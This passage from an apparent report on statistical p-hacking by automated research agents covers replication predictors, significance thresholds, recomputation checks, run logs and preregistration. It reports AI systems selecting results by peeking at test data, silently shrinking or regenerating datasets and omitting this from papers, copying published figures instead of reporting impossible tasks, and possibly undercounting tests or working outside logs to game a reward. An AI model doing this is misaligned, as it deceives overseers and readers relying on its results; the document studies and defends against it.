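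That requirement is easier to meet than the p-value of about 0.0003 needed under the simple formula Φ(z − 1.96). The formula assumes that the test statistic has a standard deviation of 1 across repeats. In one of Berrar's multi-dataset comparisons, the standard deviation was only about 0.78, which makes a strong result more likely to recur. In cross-validation, a t-test on ten folds needs a larger gap to reach the same p-value. The relationship between p-values and replication therefore depends on the experiment's design as well as the field.

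All these figures assume that the original experiment was typical. In one set of Berrar's simulations, the better algorithm won on about 15 of 20 datasets on average, and about 54% of the 1,000 repeats were significant. In 90 of the repeats, however, it won on 18 of the 20 by chance. Anyone who saw only one of those 90 repeats would calculate a p-value of 0.0004 and, using Berrar's simplest formula, a 99% chance of replication. An agent that could draw fresh data would have an even chance of getting such a result within about eight attempts.

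In another simulation, he compared two identical classifiers, giving one of them the correct answers to a small share of the test cases to create differences of a chosen size. When that share was 7%, the classifier with the answers did significantly better in about 97% of the repeats. He doesn't pursue the worrying implication that information leaking from the test data into a model can produce a highly replicable result, as long as each replication repeats the leak.

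### What automated research systems have done

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a project from an idea to a finished paper. The researchers invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems' language models couldn't have seen it before.

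In their most relevant experiment, the team tested how each system chose which result to develop or report. Good practice is to choose among models using validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. The team collected five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. In the original records, candidates that did well in training and validation also did well on the test data. The team then reversed only the test scores and asked each system to choose again.

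| Candidate that the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems relied on the test scores, The AI Scientist v2 much more heavily. Such a system picks the candidate that did best on the test data and reports its result as though no others had been tested. The reversal shows that test scores affected the choice, but the percentages don't measure how much this would inflate a real paper's results. The reversed records are unnatural, since a model that does badly in validation seldom does very well on test data.

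Luo and colleagues found little sign that the systems chose favourable metrics. They offered two equally reasonable metrics and arranged the errors in the test data so that one gave a higher score. When Agent Laboratory's instructions listed a particular metric first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, whether or not it was the favourable one. When the order was reversed, it reported only the favourable metric in 3 of 10 runs in one condition, which is too few to show a pattern.

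Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four benchmarks on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 18% of the time when it saw only the benchmarks' names, and 47% when it also saw the best previous score on each. It favoured benchmarks on which high scores were easy to get, though it chose them before running anything and so wasn't selecting on its own results.

The systems also changed the data, sometimes without saying so. In one experiment, the team deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test cases, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracy of 97% or more in 4 of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or generated an easier dataset, and it sometimes left this out of its papers.

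A reader of the finished papers would have struggled to notice any of this. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect four kinds of fault, some of which they had planted. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. It caught 32% of cases of selection after seeing results when it had only the paper, and 67% when it also had the logs and code. Either way, it wrongly flagged about a quarter of clean projects for this fault.

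These systems date from 2025 and ran on older models, and the team did not test whether they selected seeds. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) suggests that the underlying problem persists in newer research loops. It measured how well gains on the score a loop was optimising carried over to a separate evaluation, where 1 means full transfer. The result was between 0.74 and 0.81 when a random search chose the changes. It was lower when an agent chose each change based on earlier scores, and the gap between the two evaluations widened as the loop went on. Both methods used the same tasks, so a mismatch between the evaluations can't explain the difference.

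### Why rerunning the reported seed misses the selection

A reviewer who doubts the agent's best-of-ten score might rerun its code. If the code sets the seed, and the software and hardware behave the same way, the reviewer will get exactly the reported score. The score is real, but the rerun can't reveal the nine lower scores that the agent left out. Reproducing the score may even increase the reviewer's confidence in a result that exists only because of the seed.

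*Build, Don't Play* (2026) gives two examples from a project in which research agents developed a program to play the video game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. In the first, the agents saved many versions of the program and picked the one with the best results. It seemed to have gained between 1.2 and 2.1 points on the seeds used for picking, but it was 0.7 points worse on unseen seeds. In the second, a program that looked ahead by playing out copies of the game seemed to win 23.6 percentage points more often. The copies had inherited the state of the random-number generator, so the program had access to what would actually happen next. The advantage vanished when each copy used new random numbers, but rerunning the original code with the original seed would have reproduced it every time.

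Fresh seeds, ideally ones that the agent didn't choose, would expose some kinds of false gain but not others.

| Source of the false gain | Rerun with the reported seeds | Rerun with fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the best seeds | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Adding seeds until the result is significant | Gain remains | Gain usually disappears |
| Tuning the new method more | Gain remains | Gain remains until someone tunes the baseline equally |
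| Omitting unfavourable benchmarks | Gain remains | Gain remains until someone tests the other benchmarks |
| Leaking test answers into the model | Gain remains | Gain remains until someone removes the leak |

The number of fresh seeds also matters. In the running example, a single new run would score below the best of ten about 91% of the time, but it would also score below an honestly reported single run half the time, so one low score is weak evidence that the reported result was selected. The average of ten new runs has a standard error of 0.16 points, which is small enough to detect an inflation of 0.77.

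### Using replicability predictors on machine-learning papers

The predictors described earlier were trained mostly on studies in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Applying them to machine learning is an extrapolation, and there are two reasons to expect it to go wrong. First, a p-value of 0.00001 in a psychology experiment usually means a large sample, a large effect or both, but in a machine-learning paper it may mean that the agent ran 1,000 seeds and found a difference of a tenth of a point. Second, some of the inputs to Altmejd and colleagues' model, such as how the experimenters paid their participants, have no equivalent in machine learning.

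What counts as replication is also less clear. A finding might hold up with new seeds but fail on new datasets and vanish when someone tunes the baseline, so a single probability of replication could be right for one of these tests and wrong for another. A laboratory would have to decide which kind of replication to reward, then collect examples of it to train a predictor.

For small experiments, the laboratory may not need a predictor. The case for a surrogate reward was that replications in social science take months and need hundreds of participants. A model that trains in ten minutes can be retrained with ten fresh seeds in under two hours, or in ten minutes on ten machines, so the laboratory could reward the agent for the replicated score. This becomes expensive for large models, where a single run may take up most of the budget and even an honest agent may have only one seed to report.

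## Dropping p-values from the predictor or tightening the threshold

The laboratory still needs a predictor when an experiment is too expensive to repeat. The simplest way to stop an agent from gaming the predictor's p-value input is to delete that input. The laboratory could also keep the p-value but require a much lower one before rewarding a result.

### Recovering a deleted p-value

Suppose an agent reports that a training programme raised employment by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points. Dividing the effect by its standard error gives a z-value of 2.5, or p = 0.012. If the paper instead gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 8.9 points, the interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is again 2 points. The p-value can also be recovered from the raw results. If 48% of one group and 43% of the other found work, and each group had about 1,240 people,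 the usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the same standard error.

A random forest doesn't do this division, but its trees can approximate it by splitting on both the estimate and its standard error. Deleting the p-value therefore removes little information unless the laboratory also deletes the test statistic, the confidence interval, the standard error and the post-hoc power. The laboratory would have to delete the effect size too, because within one dataset it tends to rise as the p-value falls, so rewarding large effects would encourage much the same search.

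### How much accuracy is left

Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, compared predictors of replication on 299 studies from psychology and behavioural economics, 42% of which had replicated. A model using information about each paper, its authors, its design and its statistics had an AUC of 0.70. A model using only the words in the study's text also scored 0.70, and combining all the predictors raised the AUC to 0.72. Leaving out the effect size and p-value made no meaningful difference.

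This suggests that the statistics are largely redundant, at least for papers by human authors. Altmejd and colleagues had found something similar when they did the reverse, as their model lost only part of its accuracy when it used only the p-value and effect size. But the evidence that removing these statistics doesn't reduce accuracy is weak. Herzenstein and colleagues describe removing only those two statistics, and their inputs also included post-hoc power, which contains the same information as the p-value. Each test used only about 60 studies, and the AUC typically varied by 0.06 between random splits, so a modest loss would have been hard to detect.

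The loss would probably be greater for an agent's papers. The model's other inputs included citation counts, the number of authors and the proportion who were full professors. These can't distinguish the agent's good findings from its bad ones, because a new paper has no citations and, if one agent writes every paper, the authors are always the same. Most of what remains is the topic, the design, and the paper's length and wording.

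Wording is the easiest of these to change. Herzenstein and colleagues found that descriptions of replicable studies tended to be detailed, complex and confident, while descriptions of studies that failed to replicate were vaguer and more positive, and used more language that projects status. They suggest that authors' wording reveals their hunches about whether a finding is true. A model trained on papers from before 2012 could predict the replicability of later ones from their text, so these habits seem fairly stable among people who aren't trying to raise a score. An agent can write a detailed and confident account of any finding, and training would reward it for doing so.

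The abstracts in the same study suggest that style becomes a weaker cue when it stops reflecting the writer's confidence. Measures of writing style had an AUC of 0.68 on the text of the study but only 0.57 on the abstract. Herzenstein and colleagues think this is because journals often prescribe how authors must write abstracts. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a similar finding by Galdin and Silbert, that generative AI made tailored job applications a weaker signal and left employers less able to identify the stronger candidates.

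A laboratory might still prefer an agent that games wording to one that games p-values, because gaming wording does less harm. But a reward based mostly on wording gives the agent very little reason to look for true findings.

### Features that are harder to fake

The laboratory could instead rely on features that are harder for the agent to change. For example, it might take the sample size directly from the survey company or data archive that supplied the data, rather than from the agent's paper. The agent could then increase the sample size only by paying for more participants or choosing a larger dataset. In a machine-learning experiment, the laboratory would have to use the number of datasets or tasks as the sample size, not the number of seeds.

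A verified sample size is a good guide to how precisely a study could measure an effect, but not to whether the effect exists. If an agent searches through 100 outcomes in a survey of 50,000 people, the sample size is the same for an outcome that looks significant by chance as for a real effect. When the dataset is fixed, the sample size is the same whatever the agent reports, so using it as an input neither encourages p-hacking nor helps to identify the better findings.

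### The case for 0.005

The laboratory could keep the p-value but demand stronger evidence. In 2018, Benjamin and colleagues (72 researchers, according to Stefan and Schönbrodt) proposed lowering the usual threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. Results between the two thresholds would count as "suggestive". *The assessment of intrinsic credibility and a new argument for p < 0.005* identifies two arguments for the change, both older than the proposal.

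One argument for tightening the threshold relies on the Bayes factor, which measures how many times as probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. For an effect that a study has 80% power to detect, a p-value of exactly 0.05 is only 2.4 times as likely as it would be with no effect, while a p-value of exactly 0.005 is about 26 times as likely. If an effect and no effect were equally plausible beforehand, the chance that there is no effect would be 29% after a p-value of 0.05 and 4% after a p-value of 0.005.

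The other argument is that a stricter threshold lowers the share of significant findings that are false. Suppose there are ten false hypotheses for every true one, and studies always detect the true ones. At a threshold of 0.05, the ten false hypotheses produce half a false positive on average for each true finding, so 33% of significant findings are false. At 0.005, the share is 5%. *Problems and alternatives of testing significance using null hypothesis and P-value* gives the same two percentages when describing the proposal. Benjamin and colleagues also pointed out that findings with p-values below 0.005 had replicated more often in large replication projects, which fits the pattern in the 103 findings that Gordon and colleagues later pooled.

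These calculations assume one planned analysis. When researchers p-hack, a stricter threshold still helps, but maybe less than it appears to. When Stefan and Schönbrodt reran their simulations with a threshold of 0.005, the worst false-positive rates fell substantially. But in the simulation by Simmons and colleagues, a threshold five times as strict cut false positives by less than a factor of three. Both simulations assume that researchers search no harder for significant results when the threshold falls. Amrhein and Greenland argued that the new threshold would make p-hacking and selective reporting worse, an objection that appears in *A Gentle Introduction to the Comparison Between Null Hypothesis Testing and Bayesian*.

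Lakens and colleagues, another large group, made the main reply in *Justify Your Alpha* (2018), arguing that researchers should choose a threshold for each study and explain their choice. *Statistical significance and its critics* also favours thresholds that suit the context. Sample size is a good reason to vary the threshold. *How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence for or against* points out that with more than 10,000 observations, a threshold of 0.05 will often produce spurious significant results, while a very strict threshold in a small study would miss many real effects. But an agent that could justify its own threshold could choose it after seeing the results, so the laboratory would have to set it.

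A new threshold of 0.005 might not change how an agent behaves if its reward keeps rising as the p-value falls, because the agent already has a reason to go far below 0.005.

### Allowing for the search

Anyone setting a significance threshold that accounts for p-hacking has to anticipate how researchers will respond to it. McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, calculate such a threshold using a simple model. A researcher collects and tests one dataset after another until a result is significant or an unpredictable deadline arrives, then reports the best result. The deadline can also represent running out of money or patience.

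Let γ be the chance of completing another try before the deadline, and let *s* be the significance threshold. If there is no effect, each try misses with probability 1 − *s*, so the researcher goes on to another try with probability γ(1 − *s*). The average number of tries is 1/(1 − γ(1 − *s*)). The share of reported studies with a false positive is the threshold multiplied by that number:

*s* / (1 − γ(1 − *s*)).

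To keep this share at a chosen level α, such as 5%, the threshold has to be

*s* = α(1 − γ)/(1 − αγ).

McCloskey and Michaillat estimated γ from how often research projects end without results. Of 249 funded social-science projects, 23 produced no results and another 45 were never written up. γ is 91% if only the first group counts as ending without results, and 73% if both do. Medical studies gave a similar range. With γ at 80%, the threshold that keeps false positives at 5% is about 0.01, or a z-value of roughly 2.57 instead of 1.96. The published version, *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2024), also recommends dividing the usual threshold by five.

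With the correction, the researcher p-hacks slightly more, averaging 4.8 tries instead of 4.2, because significance is harder to reach. The stricter threshold offsets the extra tries. The correction also works when the tries are overlapping analyses of one dataset, as long as their test statistics are not negatively correlated, although it may then be stricter than necessary. A study of a real effect with 80% power needs fewer than 1.25 tries on average, so most of the searching happens where there is little or nothing to find.

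### When searching costs almost nothing

Dividing by five is right only for researchers who search about as much as the people in those projects. McCloskey and Michaillat say the threshold should be stricter for teams with more time or money, and when technology makes p-hacking easier. They were thinking of changes such as online surveys. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) also assumes that p-hacking becomes more burdensome as researchers do more of it, because experiment sites are scarce, searching takes time and repeated p-hacking damages a reputation. These constraints hardly apply to an agent running another regression on data it already has.

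Fishman and Sekeres tried to measure how much faster searching has become. According to a summary by dyb, a Claude agent took 14 minutes for a reproduction that they compared with 40 hours of human work, so they treat searching as about 172 times faster. This rough estimate compares one automated run with the fastest human reanalysis in a set of 41 papers. The average human reanalysis took 13 days.

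The table applies McCloskey and Michaillat's formula to larger searches. When γ is 80%, a researcher has time for four tries on average. The last row assumes 172 times as many tries. The two right-hand columns describe an honest researcher who runs one planned analysis in a study designed for 80% power at the usual threshold.

| Tries possible before the deadline, on average | False positives at p ≤ 0.05 | Threshold that keeps false positives at 5% | Honest study's power at the new threshold | Sample needed to restore 80% power |
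|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21% | 0.010 | 59% | 1.5 times as large |
| 40 | 68% | 0.0013 | 34% | 2.1 times as large |
| 688 | 97% | 0.00008 | 12% | 2.9 times as large |

The last row is an illustration, because the original model counts new datasets, while Fishman and Sekeres measured the cost of new analyses, which overlap. But the necessary threshold still falls towards zero as the number of possible tries grows, so no fixed threshold keeps false positives at 5%.

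Unlike a journal, a laboratory controls the agent's computing budget, so it can estimate how many analyses the agent could run and could set the threshold accordingly. But it would have to update the threshold whenever the agent became faster, and the tighter threshold would penalize an honest agent, as shown in the table.

Fishman and Sekeres conclude that a stricter threshold is worse than making authors disclose more of their analyses. A stricter threshold leads researchers to search for longer, and readers still see only the results that passed. Disclosure helps only if the number of analyses disclosed rises with the number run. *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* shows this with a model in which each analysis either favours the hypothesis or doesn't. Suppose a journal asks for five favourable analyses, and each independent analysis of a false hypothesis has a 5% chance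 of being favourable. An author who runs 20 analyses has only a 0.3% chance of finding at least five. The chance rises to 56% with 100 analyses and 97% with 200.

If the journal instead required a quarter of all 200 analyses to be favourable, a false hypothesis would almost never pass, because it would produce only about ten favourable results. A true hypothesis that passes half its tests would produce about 100. This rule works only if the journal knows that the author ran 200 analyses.

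Using data from 103 economics papers, Fishman and Sekeres estimate that a paper would now need about 7,000 favourable checks, instead of 50, to keep the share of false findings among accepted papers at 5%. They use this number to argue that counting checks is the wrong approach, not as a standard to follow. They propose that researchers commit to a full list of reasonable analyses before seeing the results, so that someone can audit the whole list. But in Sekeres's later model, an author who can test enough hypotheses will eventually find a false one that passes, even if an editor sees every analysis of it.

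### What honest research loses

Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 would cut the power of an honest study from 80% to about 50%. Restoring 80% power would require a 70% larger sample, according to *Statistical significance*, an article on medical imaging research. It also cites Ioannidis's estimate that about a third of past significant results in biomedicine would become merely suggestive. Many of those results are probably useful, since even barely significant results in the Cochrane trials usually get the direction of the effect right.

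If the laboratory rewarded only results that passed the stricter threshold, the agent would also have less reason to report the rest. Human researchers face a similar problem. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. A laboratory that filtered its agent's output this way would lose much of what the agent had learned about which effects are small or absent.

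*Manipulating the Alpha Level Cannot Cure Significance Testing* argues for abandoning thresholds and judging the combined evidence from several independent studies. That would avoid the loss, but the laboratory turned to a predictor because it couldn't wait for those studies.

Deleting the statistics also hides the difference between weak and strong results. A predictor with no information about the strength of the evidence would treat a finding at p = 0.04 like one at p = 0.001, although findings with very low p-values replicated far more often in Gordon and colleagues' pooled data. An agent that measured its outcome more carefully, and so got a more precise estimate from the same number of participants, would receive no credit for it.

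A p-value of 0.01 can come from one planned analysis or from 69 tries, and neither remedy distinguishes the two cases. Deleting the statistics removes both p-values from the predictor's input, and a threshold of 0.005 rejects both.

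## Recomputing p-values from data, code and run logs

To find out whether an agent searched for its p-value, a laboratory has to look at how the agent produced it. The laboratory could check whether the numbers in the paper are consistent with each other, rerun the analysis on the data, or read the run log to see what else the agent tried. The table shows which faults each check can detect.

| Fault in the agent's paper | Comparing the paper's numbers | Rerunning the analysis | Reading the run log |
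|---|---|---|---|
| The p-value doesn't match its test statistic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent invented numbers that fit together | No | Yes | Yes |
| The code contains a mistake | No | Only if the checker writes new code | Only if someone reads the code |
| The agent reported the best of 20 analyses | No | No | Yes |
| Someone picked the best of 20 agents' reports | No | No | Only if the log covers all 20 agents |

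### Numbers that don't fit together

Many statistical results consist of linked numbers. For a t-test, the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (roughly the sample size minus the number of quantities estimated) determine the p-value. Statcheck, a program written for psychology papers, finds such results in the text and recalculates each p-value. If a paper reports a t-statistic of 1.90 with 38 degrees of freedom and p = 0.03, statcheck flags it, because the correct p-value is 0.065. A similar check works for averages. Twenty people who answer in whole numbers can't have an average of 3.48, because their average must be a multiple of 0.05.

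These checks take seconds, and they would catch a researcher who reported a p-value of 0.06 as 0.049 but left the test statistic unchanged. They are much less useful against a coding agent, which can copy its results from the statistical software. An agent that invented a test statistic could calculate a matching p-value. The Beatles study by Simmons and colleagues would pass too, because every number in it was accurate.

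### Rerunning the agent's code

If an agent invented a result, its code won't calculate that result from the original data. But the agent could write a script that just prints the invented number, so someone also has to confirm that the script calculates it. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues used an automated audit to look for results that were typed into a script instead of calculated from the data.

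Checking published analyses has traditionally taken a lot of skilled work. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, cite a project in which 507 analysts spent several years reanalysing 100 studies. Agents can now do much of this work. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, gave two agents the original code and data from 54 papers and tested them on 221 tasks, such as reporting a particular coefficient from a table. For all but ten tasks, the team had already run the code three times by hand and got the published result each time, so wrong answers on those tasks could be attributed to the agent rather than to the code or data.

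Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code answered every question correctly for 78.0% of the papers, compared with 35.8% for Codex. Much of the difference came from code that no longer ran as supplied, because it needed missing software packages or used file paths from the author's computer. Claude Code fixed all of these problems. Codex gave no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, even though the team had given it extra repair instructions. Memory of the papers probably explains little of these scores, since Claude Code could identify the title, authors, journal and year of only 11.1% of the papers.

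Even Claude Code's error rate of 6.6% would cause many false alarms if most results were sound. Suppose an agent fabricates 10 of its 1,000 results and the checker catches all 10. The checker would also fail to reproduce about 65 of the 990 sound results, so only about 13% of its alarms would point to a fabrication. A laboratory checking its own agent should do better, because it can save the agent's software environment and leave the checker little to repair.

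### Rewriting the analysis from its description

Rerunning code also repeats any mistakes in it. To find them, a checker can write new code from the paper's description of its methods. Kohler and colleagues tested whether agents could do this for 48 papers whose original code was known to reproduce the published results. The agents received each paper's data and a description of its methods, but not the original code, the results or the paper itself.

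The agents' coefficients had the same sign as the published ones between 78% and 91% of the time, depending on the system. Guessing a positive sign every time would have scored 68%. The best system's estimates fell within the published 95% confidence intervals more than 80% of the time. P-values were harder to recover, with the best system coming within 2% of the published value in 54% of cases and the worst in 15%. The scores for signs and confidence intervals leave out coefficients that the agents failed to produce, which were nearly a fifth of the total.

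The largest share of the mismatches came from the papers, which often left out details the agents needed. One paper didn't explain how its dataset coded political parties, and an agent used the wrong code for the Democrats. The agents were also inconsistent. When the team reran two of the systems on 20 papers, about half of the coefficients differed significantly between runs of the same system. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence that the original code was wrong.

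Holtdirk and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used Claude Opus 4.7 to reanalyse 180 studies from SCORE. For the 169 studies with a usable estimate, the model reached the original conclusion 80% of the time but came close to the original effect size only 24% of the time. Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of these studies. On those, the model matched the original conclusion 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the humans, and the effect size 40% of the time, compared with 28%. Some of the humans may have chosen their own analysis instead of trying to match the paper, so their lower match rates don't necessarily mean they were less accurate.

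Removing the methods section from the paper left the model's success rate on effect sizes at 24%, and giving it only the abstract reduced the rate to 22%. The model therefore seems to have relied more on its own idea of a sensible analysis than on the paper's description. An agent that works this way could confirm that a conclusion is reasonable but might not notice when the code doesn't match the description.

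### Checkers that can see the expected answer

The remaining ten tasks in Alizadeh and colleagues' benchmark were impossible because the necessary data were missing, and the correct response was to report this. The table shows how often the agents did so.

| What the agents received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and available data | 100% | 100% |
| The same materials and the published paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
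| The same materials, the paper and a request to match its results | 70.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents could read the paper, they sometimes copied the published number instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. The request in the last row was confirmatory, meaning the agents were asked to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to those in the paper.

The team blames this confirmatory prompt for weakening both agents' ability to recognise impossible tasks. But the agents never received the prompt without the paper, so the second row is the fair comparison. Codex did much worse with the prompt than with the paper alone. Claude Code did slightly better, with 21 correct answers out of 30 instead of 19, so seeing the paper seems to explain its decline. The numbers are small, since each agent attempted ten tasks three times. Holtdirk and colleagues also compared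 a confirmatory prompt with a critical one, and how often the model recovered the effect size differed by only four percentage points. Their model had data to analyse and instructions not to copy the paper's statistics, which may have limited the prompt's influence.

None of the ten tasks involved a fabricated result, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well agents detect fabrication. But a checker that copies numbers from the paper would confirm fabricated ones too. A laboratory can prevent this by hiding the results from the checking agent and using an ordinary program to compare the numbers afterwards, as Kohler and colleagues did. In early versions of their system, agents that could see the results often copied them.

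Even perfect recomputation of p-values would miss p-hacking. The significant results that agents found in the simulated trials came from working code and the data supplied, so rerunning the code would return the same p-values. In a statistics blog post, *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica expects automated checks of this kind to become routine and authors to plan their research to pass them, but an agent that selects among accurate results already passes them.

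### Correcting for the number of tests

If the laboratory knows how many tests the agent ran, it can adjust the p-values. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, K, up to a maximum of 1. This is equivalent to dividing the significance threshold by K. With a threshold of 0.05 and no real effects, each test has at most a 0.05/K chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is at most the sum of these chances, which is 0.05, even if the tests overlap.

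If the lowest p-value from 20 tests is 0.03, a Bonferroni correction multiplies it by 20, giving 0.60. The exact figure for independent tests is 0.46, so the correction is somewhat too strict. It can be much too strict when tests overlap. In the simulation by Simmons and colleagues, 72 analyses produced as many false positives as 18 to 24 independent tests would, depending on the threshold, but a Bonferroni correction would multiply the p-value by 72.

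The Holm correction gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and sometimes keeps more findings. It ranks the p-values and compares the lowest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2. Bonferroni compares all of them with 0.0125 and keeps only the first. Holm compares the second with 0.0167 and keeps that too, then stops because 0.03 is above 0.025. Both methods compare the lowest p-value with 0.05/K, so Holm makes no difference for an agent that reports only its best result.

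The share of an agent's analyses that came out significant can mislead, because an agent could raise it by adding minor variations of an analysis that was already significant. Claude Code summarised its results with this share when Jessica asked it to vary the analysis in one of her own papers. Jessica objects that the share isn't a probability, because the analyses are not random draws from anything.

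### Why counting the executed tests fails

A Bonferroni or Holm correction is valid only if the list of tests was fixed before anyone saw the data. Gunsilius and colleagues explain that the list must also contain every analysis the agent would have reported on any dataset, even analyses it never ran on this dataset. The agent that looked at a graph and then tested only women might have tested men or older people if the data had been different, so the correct number of tests, K, is much larger than 1.

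The count of specifications can be unreliable, as the minimum-wage experiment shows. GPT-6.1-Sol reported p = 0.027 for its main finding. It counted 26 specifications, and a Holm correction raised the p-value to 0.70. But when Gunsilius and colleagues reran Sol on random samples of the restaurants, its counts ranged from 6 to 194. In another 200 runs on the full dataset, with the treatment shuffled so that it had no effect, the counts ranged from 12 to 1,252. A count of 6 would correct 0.027 to 0.16, while a count of 38 or more would raise it to the maximum of 1. The corrected p-value therefore depends heavily on how far the agent happened to search.

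The 26 specifications also left out analyses that the agent might have reported. In between 25% and 36% of the reruns, the agent chose an analysis that wasn't on the original list, and the reruns included 129 distinct analyses in all. Correcting for all of them would be valid, but it would raise a p-value of 0.027 to 1, even though Sol's choice depended only partly on the results.

Even a complete list fixed in advance controls the error rate only on average over everything the agent might report. Suppose an agent has two independent analyses, A and B, and neither measures a real effect. It reports A by default and switches to B only when B's p-value is 0.05 or less. The Bonferroni correction for two tests doubles each p-value, which keeps false positives to just under 5% of all reports. But half of the reports about B are still significant after the correction, because half of B's p-values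 below 0.05 are also below 0.025.

The selection multiplier explains the difference. The agent reports B 5% of the time overall but always reports it when its p-value is 0.05 or less, so B's multiplier is 20. A's multiplier is 1, so a correction of 2 is too large for A and far too small for B. Gunsilius and colleagues prove that when there are no real effects, K is at least as large as the average multiplier, weighted by how often the agent reports each analysis. A particular analysis can still have a multiplier well above K. They replay the agent on new samples of the data instead of counting analyses.

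### The agents' own corrections

Agents sometimes apply these corrections without being asked. In the simulated trials with no effects, Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all of their significant main findings for multiple tests, while GPT-6-Luna corrected 58%. But Gunsilius and colleagues found a corrected p-value in the opening of only 7% to 25% of the reports with a significant main result, depending on the model, and never in the main finding.

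The agents were also inconsistent. Sol reported the same analysis on all 49 simulated datasets with a real effect, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the runs and made no correction in the other nine. After these corrections, 30 of the 49 effects were still significant. Nine of the effects that lost significance had uncorrected p-values between 0.003 and 0.02, above the corrected threshold of 0.0028. Three of the uncorrected runs kept findings with p-values in the same range. Whether Sol accepted a real effect therefore depended partly on whether it happened to make a correction.

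A laboratory could require agents to put the corrected p-value in the headline and pass that to the predictor. But an agent rewarded for a low corrected p-value would have a reason to undercount its tests, so the laboratory would need its own record of what the agent ran.

### What a run log needs

The system that runs the agent's code should write the log, and the agent shouldn't be able to change or delete it. The agent's own account isn't a safe substitute, as Luna's misleading notes on the immigration surveys showed.

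The log also has to cover more than the scripts the agent saves. The agents in the minimum-wage experiment did most of their early exploration by typing code directly into the command line, which a folder of finished scripts would miss. Some agents also changed the final script while writing the report, so the log should keep every version and the time of each change.

The log should store results as well as commands, because one command can run a thousand regressions in a loop. It should also record when the agent looked at the data, since a graph or a table of group averages can guide a choice as effectively as a formal test. In the experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues, 94% of the agents inspected the data in the first tenth of their work. The log can show what an agent saw before it made a choice, but not always why it made that choice, because the GPT models return only summaries of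 their reasoning.

For a machine-learning experiment, each log entry needs the seed, hyperparameters, code version, dataset and score. The log should include runs that crashed and runs that the agent stopped early, because an agent can watch the score during training and abandon an unlucky seed. If the laboratory assigned the seeds in order, a gap in the sequence would reveal a missing run.

A log is complete only if the agent can't work anywhere else. An agent that can copy the data to another computer can try different analyses there, then run only its chosen analysis in the logged environment. Kohler and colleagues faced a similar problem because their agents could have cheated by opening the original code or results. They gave each agent its own workspace, scanned every file location and web address it used, and had a language model review each run for violations.

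### Fixing the plan before the agent sees the data

A complete log still can't show which analyses the agent would have run on different data. Preregistration removes the need to guess, because the researcher publishes the hypothesis, outcome, exclusions and statistical test before collecting the data. The number of tests to correct for, K, is then the number of main analyses in the plan, so a plan with only one needs no correction.

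A laboratory could make an agent commit to its analysis before seeing the data by first giving it only a description of the variables. The agent would write its plan and code, perhaps testing the code on made-up data with the same structure, and the laboratory would store both before releasing the real data. For machine learning, the plan should also fix the benchmarks, the number of seeds and the amount of tuning for the baseline.

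The laboratory would then have to compare the log with the plan, because agents can go beyond their plans, as Claude Code did on the immigration surveys. Extra analyses do no harm if the predictor receives only the p-value from the planned analysis. The agent can then check its work without penalty, whereas a reward based on the total number of tests would discourage useful checks.

Gunsilius and colleagues point out that planning everything in advance limits the flexibility that makes coding agents useful, and an agent may find a problem in the data that the plan didn't anticipate. The laboratory could allow changes to the plan and use the log to confirm that the agent made them before it saw any results. A plan for an old, well-known dataset may not be blind, because the model's training data may have included discussion of the results.

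### Preregistering for the next language model

Researchers increasingly use language models to turn text into data, for example by having a model label thousands of product reviews as positive or negative. Researchers can choose the model and prompt, which adds to their analytic flexibility, and Baumann and colleagues warned in 2025 that this makes p-hacking easier. Someone can reword a prompt until the labels support the hypothesis, then report only that prompt. Rerunning the reported prompt on the same model may well return the same labels.

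Ordinary preregistration gives little protection against LLM-based p-hacking, because the model already exists and the researcher can try many prompts before registering one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the whole procedure and a rule for which future models are eligible, then running the procedure on the first eligible model released after registration.

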